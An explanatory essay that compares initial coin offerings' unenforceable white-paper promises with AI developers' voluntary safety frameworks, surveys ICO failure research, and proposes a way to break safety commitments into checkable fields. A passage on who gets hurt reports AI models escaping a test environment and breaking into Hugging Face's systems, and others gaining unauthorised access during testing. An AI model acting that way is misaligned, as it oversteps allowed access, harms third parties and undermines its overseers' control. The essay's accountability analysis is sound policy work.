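# Checking AI developers' voluntary safety promises: lessons from initial coin offerings

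## What coin offerings sold and what AI safety frameworks promise

An initial coin offering (ICO) is a public sale of digital tokens to fund a product or network that usually does not yet exist. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries nobody can secretly change. The seller says the token will have a use or a value. In 2017 and the first half of 2018, more than a thousand ICOs raised about $24 billion, largely based on documents describing what their promoters planned to build.

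A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches given thresholds. Several of the largest developers of general-purpose AI have published one since 2023, at first without a legal duty to. Much of what these policies describe also lies in the future, including safeguards for models that nobody has trained yet.

Outsiders assessing a coin offering or an AI safety framework must decide how much to rely on a published promise, though tokens and AI models have little in common as products. The ICO boom ended within a few years and left a record of what happened to its promises, but many AI safety promises are not yet due.

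### How a coin offering worked

*Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) explains the token with a vending machine analogy. Suppose Coca-Cola had paid for its first vending machines by selling tokens that the machines might one day accept. The buyers would own no part of Coca-Cola. They would care about how many tokens there were and how much people wanted a Coke from a machine, not about the company's share price.

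The promoters of an ICO began with a white paper describing the product, the team and the terms of sale. It often included a roadmap, a list of future steps, many of them dated. White papers were voluntary, and their contents varied a good deal. In *Initial Coin Offerings*, Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2018) studied 1,520 offerings and found that only some issuers gave a budget for the money or barred their own executives from selling tokens for a set period.

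The promoters next decided how many tokens would exist, what share of them to sell and how to set the price. Most created the tokens as smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain built to run such programs. A smart contract carries out set rules automatically, and an important rule here limited the supply of tokens. Howell and colleagues compare the token to a stadium seat that the owner sells before building the stadium. The seat keeps its value partly because adding more seats is physically hard, whereas an ICO had to rely on code to limit supply.

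After the sale, the promoters tried to get the token listed on an exchange, where buyers could trade it. The team still had to build the product, with money it already held. A buyer could therefore sell at a profit before any product existed, and the promoters kept the money they had raised even if the team never built one. In its most basic form, as Howell and colleagues note, an ICO cost the issuer almost nothing, whereas a company that sells shares to the public for the first time pays underwriters and lawyers and takes on continuing disclosure duties.

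Cohney and colleagues report that 453 ICOs raised about $6.58 billion in 2017, and another 684 raised about $17.47 billion in the first six months of 2018. For comparison, Facebook raised $16 billion when it went public in 2012. The average ICO raised roughly $15 million in the first period and $26 million in the second, though a few very large sales pull the averages up. The totals are estimates from CoinSchedule, a website that tracked offerings. Howell and colleagues could find a public figure for the amount raised for only 580 of the 1,520 ICOs they studied. Within months of the 2018 peak, token prices had fallen to a fraction of their highs.

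Buyers could rely on whatever the smart contract actually did. If the promoters had written a supply limit into the code and left themselves no way to change it, the limit held without a court having to enforce it. But most of what buyers had paid for depended on things code could not enforce, such as the team finishing its network. Tokens seldom carried a share in the company or a vote on how it was run, and Cohney and colleagues describe buyers as lacking any established legal means of enforcing the promises, including the promise to build the network at all. Securities law might have helped, since it imposes duties on anyone who sells an investment to the public, but whether a given token counted as a security was the main unsettled legal question of the boom. A disappointed buyer's most practical remedy was to sell the token to someone more optimistic about the project.

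### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It describes the tests that will show whether a model is near a threshold and the safeguards required if it is. The safeguards are mainly measures to stop users from misusing the model and security to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. All twelve companies promised some safeguards against misuse. Nine gave conditions under which they would hold back a release, and eight gave conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

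OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced that risk. A model at the Critical level opens up an unprecedented route to severe harm, and safeguards must be in place even during its development. In biology and chemistry, a High model gives real help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known threat.

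OpenAI staff test the model and report the results, and a second report covers the safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, so everyone involved works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

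The public mostly learns how a developer applied its standing framework to a particular model from the system card, the report that the developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and safeguards. Whether a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds can be a close judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out was becoming harder and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

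OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows the whole sequence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities and would slow development until the right safeguards were ready. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), reporting that, given the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released Astra broadly two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the rating and the strengthened protections.

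An outsider can follow the rule from threshold to release here, which is more than most white papers allowed. The steps in between are harder to check. As quoted by Fortune (2026), in an article on experts' suspicion that OpenAI had already crossed its own safety limits, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Whether "cannot rule out" triggers that clause, and whether slowing down satisfies it, depends on how OpenAI reads its own text and on what safeguards it had already specified by early August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was also revising the framework.

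In a white paper, a team promised unconditionally to build something. In a safety framework, a developer's central promises are to take certain actions if a model has certain capabilities. A developer that doesn't act breaks such a promise only once a model has those capabilities, and the developer runs most of the tests that determine whether it does.

### Where the promises came from and who makes them now

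The first joint promises were looser. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights, to share safety information with one another and to tell the public more about what their models could and could not do. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to look for dangers without saying how the findings would affect the decision to release a model.

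Safety frameworks are meant to fill that gap. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do so, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each also promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France.

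METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six signatories that still had no framework in December 2025, among them Mistral AI, the leading French developer, and Inflection, which had also signed the White House commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found frameworks at five of nine leading developers in July 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had none. The table lists the five frameworks and the harm each company has in mind. Anthropic's entry reflects its update of 8 July.

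| Developer | Framework | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | The most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence; no figure |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | "Severe" and "significant" harm; no figure |
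| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes, which Meta describes in words for each type of risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |

Two companies that both promise to prevent catastrophe may therefore be promising quite different things.

AI developers may also be promising less than they used to. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that early versions of Anthropic's policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that total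 risk depends on every developer, and that if the careful ones stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious and may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the stronger promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pause pledges, and its reviewers complained of a moving goalpost.

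The law has begun to require some kind of framework. Anthropic lists a published framework among the key requirements of a California statute in force since January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) has written a separate document to comply with that statute and the European rules. The voluntary policies remain in place alongside the legally required ones, and OpenAI's covers practices that go beyond the law.

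### Where the two cases match and where they part

The analogy between ICOs and AI safety frameworks can suggest where to look for problems in the frameworks, but it is not evidence that those problems exist. The failure rate among token sellers, for example, cannot be used to estimate the failure rate among AI developers.

Most obviously, both sets of promises concern things that do not exist yet. Anthropic's plans for models that could automate research include "moonshot" security projects and a system of logs and analysis covering all of its critical development work. It publishes its goals in what it calls a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and says that they are "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, discusses structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of the kind that aviation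 and nuclear power use. OpenAI treats these as an "aspirational north star". Outsiders can ask for evidence of work in progress, as a careful token buyer could, but they cannot inspect what has not been built.

Both audiences also know less than the seller, and the gap is arguably worse for AI. A token buyer with the right skills could read the smart contract and compare it with the white paper, as Cohney and colleagues did. The public cannot read a frontier model's training logs or rerun the internal tests, and Anthropic redacts sensitive details from the risk reports it publishes.

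An ICO issuer received cash on the day of the sale, before delivering what it had promised. The parallel with AI is looser. OpenAI gives building trust as one purpose of its framework, and trust is valuable to a company that needs customers, staff and patient governments. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien asked whether the White House commitments would be a first step towards regulation or an obstacle to it. If a promise helps delay a law, the developer benefits well before anyone can tell whether it kept the promise. But nobody has measured these benefits, and a developer may publish a framework simply because it intends to follow it.

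The penalties for failure are weak in both cases. Token buyers could not enforce the promises they were given. AI developers can rewrite their voluntary frameworks, and all twelve of the policies that METR compared provide for updates. Policies need to change in a field that moves this fast, but the clause that lets a company strengthen its policy also lets it weaken it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its word must first establish which version was in force. Vague wording weakens the penalties further. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds commitments so loose that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

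The analogy breaks down in three places, and each changes the job of checking.

AI developers already sell working products to very large numbers of people, whereas an ICO buyer in 2017 usually had nothing to try out. Some of the promised safeguards are also already running. Anthropic, for instance, undertakes to maintain or improve its existing filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can test such filters now by attacking them, and they can compare each new model's system card with the framework. But a working product can also mislead, because a model's skill at writing software is no evidence that its developer will have adequate security ready for the next model. A missing safeguard may also go unnoticed until someone needs it, whereas ICO buyers noticed when the product was missing.

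Frontier developers are also large and easy to identify. Someone checking an ICO might first have to establish whether the people behind it were real. Cohney and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found warning signs, such as plagiarised white papers and fake founder profiles, in about a fifth of the ICOs it examined. A person checking a frontier developer's promise can skip that step and go straight to the developer's record, and a regulator or court knows whom to summon. But with more than a thousand ICOs, researchers could work out which features of an offering were associated with success. A dozen or so frameworks are too few for that kind of analysis, so each promise needs judging on its own wording and its developer's conduct.

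The last difference is who gets hurt. A failed ICO mainly hurt people who had chosen to buy its tokens, and refunding them would have repaired most of the damage. A broken safety promise can injure people who never bought anything. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards, to allow full testing of their abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during testing, after the company mistakenly gave them an internet connection. Hugging Face's loss did not come from a purchase, so refunding OpenAI's subscribers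 would not have repaired it. Someone checking a safety promise therefore has to ask whom it protects and whether those people can hold the developer to it. Timing also matters more for safety promises than it did for ICOs. A token buyer could still be repaid years after a promise failed, though buyers had no established way to compel repayment, but nothing can reverse the deaths of thousands of people, which is the scale of harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

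## How often coin offerings delivered what they promised

At most about half of the start-ups that sold tokens finished the product they had described, and the true share is probably lower. Estimates vary widely because some researchers checked whether a start-up was still posting on Twitter, while others looked for a website, a working product or signs of fraud.

Few offerings had safeguards to hold teams to their roadmaps. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli (2020), in *ICO investors*, examined 306 offerings that had each raised more than $1 million. Only 4% set milestones for releasing the money to the team, and only 4% left the money with an independent custodian.

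### What the researchers counted

The widely reported 2018 figure that more than half of ICOs failed within four months comes from *Digital Tulips?*, by the Boston College finance researchers Benedetti and Kostovetsky (2018). They assembled data on 4,003 ICOs, some of them only planned. According to Bloomberg's *Half of ICOs Die Within Four Months After Token Sales Finalized*, they measured survival using the 2,390 that had finished selling. They found that 44.2% of these were still active 120 days after the sale.

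CoinDesk's *More Than Half of ICOs Fail Within 4 Months, Study Suggests* (2018) explains that the researchers assumed a project had died if it posted no tweets in the fifth month. But a team may stop tweeting because the sale is over and it has gone back to programming, and a team that is building nothing can tweet every day. The figure is therefore better evidence of whether projects kept promoting themselves than of whether they delivered what they promised.

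Howell and colleagues used a stricter definition of failure. They counted an issuer as failed only if it had no active website, its token did not appear on the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap, and internet searches found no other sign that it still existed. By November 2018, 30% of their 1,520 ICOs met all three conditions, even though the sample included 254 sales that were still running or had fallen through. They found far fewer failures than Benedetti and Kostovetsky despite checking later, so much of the gap probably comes from how the studies defined failure.

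An issuer could pass this test without building much. Howell and colleagues also counted the people who named each issuer as their employer on LinkedIn. The median was three in November 2018 and four in July 2019. The averages were 12.6 and 14.3, because a few issuers had grown large. Three or four people is a small team for building a marketplace that has to attract both buyers and sellers, which is what most issuers were trying to do.

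The accounting firm EY's *Initial Coin Offerings (ICOs)* (2018) followed up on the largest ICOs of 2017, which had raised 87% of that year's ICO money. EY judged from the websites and white papers of 86 projects that 13% had a working product, meaning one that had begun to sell, and another 16% had a prototype. The remaining 71% had neither. At the end of 2017, the shares had been 5%, 11% and 84%, so there was some progress in 2018, but not much for the best-funded projects in the market.

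Some of the 25 projects with a product or prototype had also let their token buyers down. Two had suspended development. Seven accepted ordinary money as well as their own tokens, so customers no longer needed the tokens. A service called DigiPulse announced that it would drop its token. Buyers of such tokens could be left with something nobody else had a reason to buy, even if the promised product worked.

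The share of projects reported to have a prototype depends a good deal on what counts as one. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli, who also relied on the issuers' own documents, recorded a product or prototype at 51% of their 306 ICOs, while EY found one at only 16% of its projects at the end of 2017. The samples differ, but both are made up of fairly large offerings from the same boom.

A year is also a short time to build a new kind of network. Drobetz, Hornuf and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Based Crowdfunding*, followed 3,864 start-ups until March 2021 and sorted their reported progress into seven steps, from the first idea to "operating success", which meant more users or a first profit. About 50% released a full product and 19% reached operating success. Those that finished a product took about 19 months from the idea. Almost half of the start-ups that reached a working trial version never released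 a full product, so a trial version was weak evidence that a full product would follow.

These are the most favourable delivery figures in any of the studies, but there are reasons to think they are too high. The start-ups reported their own milestones on ICObench, a website that listed token sales, and the sample leaves out any start-up that reported none. The researchers also had to guess when a project had failed. They counted a start-up as failed if it had been silent for longer than three quarters of its peers had needed to reach the next step. This rule could count a team as failed when it was still working but had stopped updating its page, which would make the delivery figures too low.

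None of these studies compares the dates in roadmaps with the dates of delivery. Drobetz and colleagues come closest, because they record when start-ups reported reaching each step, but not when the start-ups had promised to reach it. A project that finished two years late would still count as a success.

Start-ups that go quiet, build nothing, deliver late or set out to steal have failed in different ways, and these groups only partly overlap. A fraudulent issuer may keep posting on Twitter while there is money to collect, and an honest one may run out of money and close its website. Averaging or adding the percentages would therefore produce a number with no clear meaning.

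### How much the crash explains

Token prices collapsed in 2018. EY calculated that a portfolio of the 2017 tokens bought on 1 January 2018 would have lost 66% of its value by early September. Of the 141 tokens it tracked, 86% were trading below their initial listing price, and 30% had lost substantially all their value.

These losses are poor evidence of broken promises. Fahlenbrach and Frattaroli found that the most important influence on an ICO buyer's return was the price of Ether, the Ethereum blockchain's own currency, which no token issuer controlled. Prices could also rise sharply before issuers had time to make much progress on the product. Benedetti and Kostovetsky calculated an average return of 179% between the sale and the opening price on the first day of trading, over an average holding period of 16 days.

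The crash may also have stopped some projects from delivering. About two thirds of the 451 traded tokens that Howell and colleagues studied in detail could be bought with Ether. A team that kept its money in Ether had less to spend as the price fell, and some honest projects probably failed for this reason.

But the crash explains only part of the losses. Drobetz and colleagues compared tokens with an index of the whole token market to remove the effect of the general fall in prices. Over 24 months, the average token did about 55 percentage points worse than the index. The index gives most weight to the largest currencies, which makes it a demanding benchmark for small tokens, but the gap is still wide.

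Ordinary business failure is harder to separate out, because start-ups often fail without a market crash or any dishonesty. EY says that a significantly higher share of traditional venture-backed software start-ups than of ICO issuers would have an early product within a year, but it gives no figure. Even with a figure, the comparison would be unfair, because venture investors choose which start-ups to fund and had turned down some of the ICO issuers. Howell and colleagues give the example of Pillar, a digital identity company whose founder failed to get venture funding and then raised $25 million in an ICO. None of the studies compares ICO issuers with equally promising start-ups of the same age that raised money in some other way, which would be a fair test.

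The failure rates therefore don't show how often teams acted in bad faith. They do suggest that a roadmap the team was not bound to follow was a poor reason to expect a finished product.

### What exaggeration earned

In economics, a *signal* is anything a seller shows buyers to convince them of a quality they cannot see. A promised launch date can be a signal, since a capable team should deliver sooner. Moral hazard is the temptation to behave badly when someone else will bear the consequences. The two combine when a seller can send a false signal and leave the buyer with the loss.

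Suppose teams A and B are selling tokens in the same week, to buyers who have a total of $20 million to spend. Each team needs two years to build its product. The buyers cannot check this, so they put more money into whichever project promises the earlier delivery date. The table gives invented amounts.

| | B promises two years | B promises one year |
|---|---|---|
| **A promises two years** | A raises $10m, B raises $10m | A raises $5m, B raises $15m |
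| **A promises one year** | A raises $15m, B raises $5m | A raises $10m, B raises $10m |

Whatever B does, A raises $5 million more by promising one year. The same is true for B, so both teams promise one year and raise $10 million each. They would have raised just as much if both had been honest. The buyers are left with two false dates, which they can't use to judge which team is better.

A penalty can remove the incentive to exaggerate if its expected cost is more than the $5 million that exaggeration brings in. If a regulator catches only one exaggerating team in four, the penalty has to exceed $20 million, which is more than either team could have raised. Another remedy is to check claims before the sale. Suppose B is honest and buyers give nothing to a team that a checker has exposed. If A exaggerates, it raises $15 million if it isn't exposed and nothing if it is. Honesty would bring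 A $10 million, so it pays better once the chance of exposure is above one in three.

Momtaz (2019), in *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard*, argues that the ICO market had no working institution to verify issuers' signals before a sale or punish false ones afterwards. Regulators did later pursue some issuers. Momtaz used language-analysis software on a sample of 495 offerings and found that issuers systematically exaggerated in their white papers. Those that exaggerated raised significantly more money in significantly less time. Their tokens had lower returns and more volatile prices when trading began, and their ventures were more likely to fail.

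Momtaz argues that the reversal occurs because no single small buyer has enough at stake to investigate a white paper, whereas a market price combines what many buyers have noticed. But the price corrects only once the token trades. By then the team has collected its money, and whoever holds the token bears most of the loss. The evidence is weakened by its reliance on software to identify exaggeration. A sincere founder with an overambitious plan may write much like a dishonest one, and overambitious plans are also more likely to fail.

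For *Trust, but verify*, Phua, Sang and colleagues spent 13 months saving copies of what issuers had reported about 5,935 ICOs on five listing websites. For 34% of the tokens, the details conflicted between sites from the start. AdHive, for example, gave the most it would raise as $17.49 million on one site and $12 million on two others, so at least one of those figures was wrong.

Phua and colleagues argue that a visible contradiction helps a dishonest issuer because it drives away careful investors early, before they take up time with questions and then don't buy. The people who remain are those who did not check. Emails from a supposed Nigerian prince work the same way, since anyone who replies to such a story has shown that they are easy to fool.

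The data fit this account fairly well. ICOs with at least one contradiction had more than three times the odds of being a scam. If one in ten consistent ICOs were scams, for example, tripling the odds would mean that one in four contradictory ones were. Ethereum's public records also showed that the accounts holding tokens from the contradictory ICOs were smaller, less diversified and less active, which suggests less experienced buyers.

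Carelessness could also produce contradictions, and the researchers tested for it. ICOs that launched shortly after news of regulatory action contained significantly fewer contradictions. Offerings with contradictions were no worse than the others in their disclosure practices or fundraising, though one might have expected them to be worse if sloppy teams were to blame. Advisers who had worked on contradictory offerings went on to get more work. The drop after regulatory news is probably the best evidence of intent, though such news might also prompt a careless issuer to correct its entries.

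Phua and colleagues also estimate that as many as 40% of the ICOs in their sample were scams, with losses of more than $12 billion. They started with scams that the public had reported to a website, checked those against news articles, message boards and regulators' records, and then used a statistical model to estimate how many other scams had gone undetected. The 40% is therefore an estimate that depends on the model's assumptions, not a count of proven frauds. The 34% with conflicting details is much more reliable because the researchers observed the conflicts directly.

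### Which signals went with success

ICOs with some features failed less often than those without them. Howell and colleagues compared ICOs that started in the same period, allowing for differences in their other features and their founders' backgrounds. The table shows how much lower the failure rate was among ICOs with each feature.

| Feature | Share of ICOs with it | Failure rate lower by |
|---|---|---|
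| Budget for the proceeds | 42% | 5–6 percentage points |
| Delayed token sales by founders and other insiders | 22% | 3 points |
| Earlier venture funding | 9% | 6–8 points |
| Public code | 53% | 9–11 points |

The result for public code comes from a separate comparison of 451 tokens that had traded for at least 90 days. Issuers with earlier venture funding also had more than twice as many staff by July 2019. These differences are useful against an overall failure rate of 30%, but a buyer who relied on any one of them would still have picked many failures.

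Two of these features might help projects deliver, but the figures do not show that they do. A founder who cannot sell tokens for a year or more will share the loss if the price falls when trading begins, and so has less reason to exaggerate. A budget lets buyers compare the team's later spending with its plan. But a competent team is more likely to write a budget and also more likely to finish its product. If competence explains both, adding a budget to a bad white paper would not help the project, and bad projects will add budgets once buyers start looking for them.

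The finding on public code also has a timing problem. Howell and colleagues collected their data from GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, in July 2019, eight months after they recorded which issuers had failed. A failed issuer might have taken its code down by then, and a surviving one had more time to publish. Public code may therefore be partly a result of survival. Buyers also learn little from public code until someone compares it with the white paper, as Cohney and colleagues did for fifty ICOs.

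To get closer to showing that a feature causes success, researchers need something that changes the feature by chance without changing the quality of the team. Howell and colleagues found this only for exchange listings, and not for budgets, delayed sales or venture funding. Exchanges charged high fees, so when token prices happened to rise just after a sale, more issuers could afford to list. The researchers isolated this luck using price movements in Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum that ICOs rarely used. When Bitcoin was above $11,000, which they took as a sign of a heated market, a listing led to considerably higher employment later. The effect was smaller but still clear between $6,000 and $11,000, and they found no clear effect below $6,000.

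Later evidence goes against two of the signals. In Drobetz and colleagues' data, 38% of start-ups with backing from a crypto fund reached a full product, compared with 51% of the rest. Start-ups with open code were also about 31% more likely, at any given time, to close before they had a full product.

The two results on investors may be compatible. Howell and colleagues studied venture investors who had bought shares in the company, which are hard to sell for years. Crypto funds could buy tokens, wait for their reputation to push up the price, and sell. Drobetz and colleagues trace the poor results to funds that traded like hedge funds, and find no such effect for funds that behaved like venture investors. A well-known backer may be reassuring only if the backer loses money when the project fails. The conflicting results on public code are harder to explain, and are a good reason not to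 treat published code as a sign of reliability.

Torsin and Pastwa sorted the text of 5,210 white papers into 30 topics and found that the topics helped somewhat to identify successful projects, with technical features the most useful. The white papers became much less informative once the token was trading. Many people who rated ICOs may not have read the white papers at all, since Florysiak and Schandlbauer (2019) found in *The Information Content of ICO White Papers* that expert ratings on ICObench had almost no connection with what the papers contained.

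### Filecoin, a promise kept late

Filecoin is a network on which people rent out spare computer storage in return for tokens. Its developer, Protocol Labs, raised about $206 million between July and September 2017, in one of the year's largest token sales. Some reports give $257 million, because the cryptocurrency that buyers paid with rose in value during the sale. The buyers included the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, and only investors who met US wealth or income rules could take part.

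Buyers in the Protocol Labs sale were paying for tokens that did not exist yet. The company would deliver them once the network was running, and buyers would then have to wait at least six more months before they could sell. Howell and colleagues note in a case study that more than two years after the sale, still nobody had received a token. The company did grow, though, from about 20 employees at the time of the sale to about 100 by November 2018, according to its general counsel.

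At that point Filecoin would have scored very differently under the studies' methods. It clearly passed the survival test that Howell and colleagues used, and it was growing much faster than the typical issuer. By EY's definitions it had a prototype at best, since it had no network on which to sell storage. The network went live on 15 October 2020, according to The Block's *Decentralized storage project Filecoin launches long-anticipated mainnet* (2020), after numerous delays and a recent investor revolt against Protocol Labs. More than 400 storage providers had taken part in testing, so buyers got a working version of what the company had described, three years after they had paid for it.

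Reports differ on how late Filecoin launched. CoinDesk reported in 2020 that the project had originally committed to a launch in mid-2019, which would make it about 15 months late. The Block's *Blockchain-based storage network Filecoin to launch mainnet in October* gives the original date as March 2020, which would make it seven months late. The outlets may have used different versions of the schedule. To settle the question, a buyer would need a dated copy of what Protocol Labs was promising when it took the money.

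## Restating a safety promise so that it can be checked

Someone checking an AI safety promise needs a dated copy of the developer's framework, just as Filecoin's buyers needed a dated copy of its schedule. They then have to pick out the promises in the framework, because developers mix facts about their models with opinions, hopes and firm rules, sometimes in a single sentence.

### Sorting the sentences

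Most sentences in a framework fall into one of seven kinds, and each kind needs a different check. The examples below come from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's policy as updated in July 2026, and Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance.

| Kind | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | OpenAI: "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability" | Ask for test results from that date |
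| Past conduct | Anthropic: it finished a round of tests three days late | Compare with dated records |
| Forecast | OpenAI: it expects to update its framework before any model reaches Critical | Wait, then compare |
| Intention | Anthropic: "We will work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review" | Look for steps taken so far |
| Conditional commitment | OpenAI: it will halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Find out whether the condition came true, then whether OpenAI acted |
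| Opinion | Anthropic, on a safety margin it had not tested for: "We believe this presents minimal risk at present" | Ask for the reasoning |
| Praise too vague to test | Anthropic: "Mitigating the risks from our models is a top priority for us" | Set it aside |

The verb in a promise doesn't reliably show what kind of promise it is. Anthropic writes "we will" both when it talks about working toward external review and when it undertakes to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It could work toward external review for years without getting there and still keep its promise, but it would break the reporting promise if it went more than six months without publishing a report. A promise with a timetable like this belongs with the conditional commitments, because it takes effect when a set time has passed.

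Some sentences mix a commitment with an opinion and need to be split first. OpenAI undertakes not to release very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Holding back the release is a commitment, but whether the safeguards are sufficient is an opinion, and OpenAI's own judgment counts. A condition can also be impossible for outsiders to observe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expresses a belief that developers can build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic's leaders could know when their belief had changed.

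Sorting also matters legally, because courts treat a false fact differently from a forecast that fails.

### Filling in eight fields

Each commitment can then go into a form with eight fields: who acts, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, what evidence would show that they did it, who decides, what exceptions apply, and who may change the text and on what notice. Any field left empty is something to ask the developer about.

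Promises by Anthropic and OpenAI show how the form works. Anthropic says, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also says it will have outside organisations evaluate a model if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing and such evaluation is "available and feasible".

The newest of the four is Anthropic's waiting period of November 2026. Häggström (2026) quotes it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic promises that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. A dash in the table means that the promise's wording does not fill that field.

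| Field | Anthropic: risk reports | OpenAI: halt at Critical | Anthropic: 14-day wait | OpenAI: outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI and outside testers |
| Trigger | The calendar | A model reaches Critical | Anthropic finishes training a frontier-advancing model | OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing |
| Duty | Publish a report | Stop developing the model | Keep the model out of capability research | Have outsiders test the model |
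| By when | Six months after the last report | — | For 14 days | — |
| Evidence | The report itself | — | — | A published account of testing, possibly redacted |
| Who decides | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | — | OpenAI |
| Exceptions | Redactions; some internal models | A clause on careless rivals | — | Testing is not "available and feasible" |
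| Who may change it, on what notice | The board; same-day publication is enough | OpenAI; no notice stated | — | OpenAI; no notice stated |

The promise to publish risk reports is nearly complete, and anyone can check whether a report has appeared. But the reports' coverage remains open, because Anthropic must include an internal model only if it determines that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already reported on. It would therefore be useful to ask which models the company was using internally on a report's coverage date but left out, and why.

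The halt at Critical lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could end it by writing down what those safeguards would be. However, it says elsewhere that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development too. An outsider could ask for the dates when development of Astra stopped, when it resumed, and when OpenAI finished the specification.

The 14-day wait has the most precise number of the four, but also the most empty fields. Anthropic would need to say who decides whether a model advances the frontier. It would also need to say whether the model may do safety research that also makes later models more capable. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures first steps that it hopes to formalise over time, so it is unclear whether the company's rules for changing its policy cover the wait.

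The promise of outside testing requires the least of OpenAI. The company decides both whether a release needs deeper testing and whether such testing is feasible, so it could release every model without outside tests and still keep the promise. A reviewer should ask what OpenAI decided on both points for each model it has released since April 2025.

Some of Anthropic's non-binding goals are easier to check than these commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal set on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The goal was to build an internal system at least as good at getting past the company's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses. A report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with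 bounties run against its biological weapons filters between April and September. Because the original goal also covered chemical weapons, a reader can ask whether the result holds for those too. Anthropic could have missed this goal without breaking a commitment, but outsiders would have known.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share evidence that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously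 ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk".

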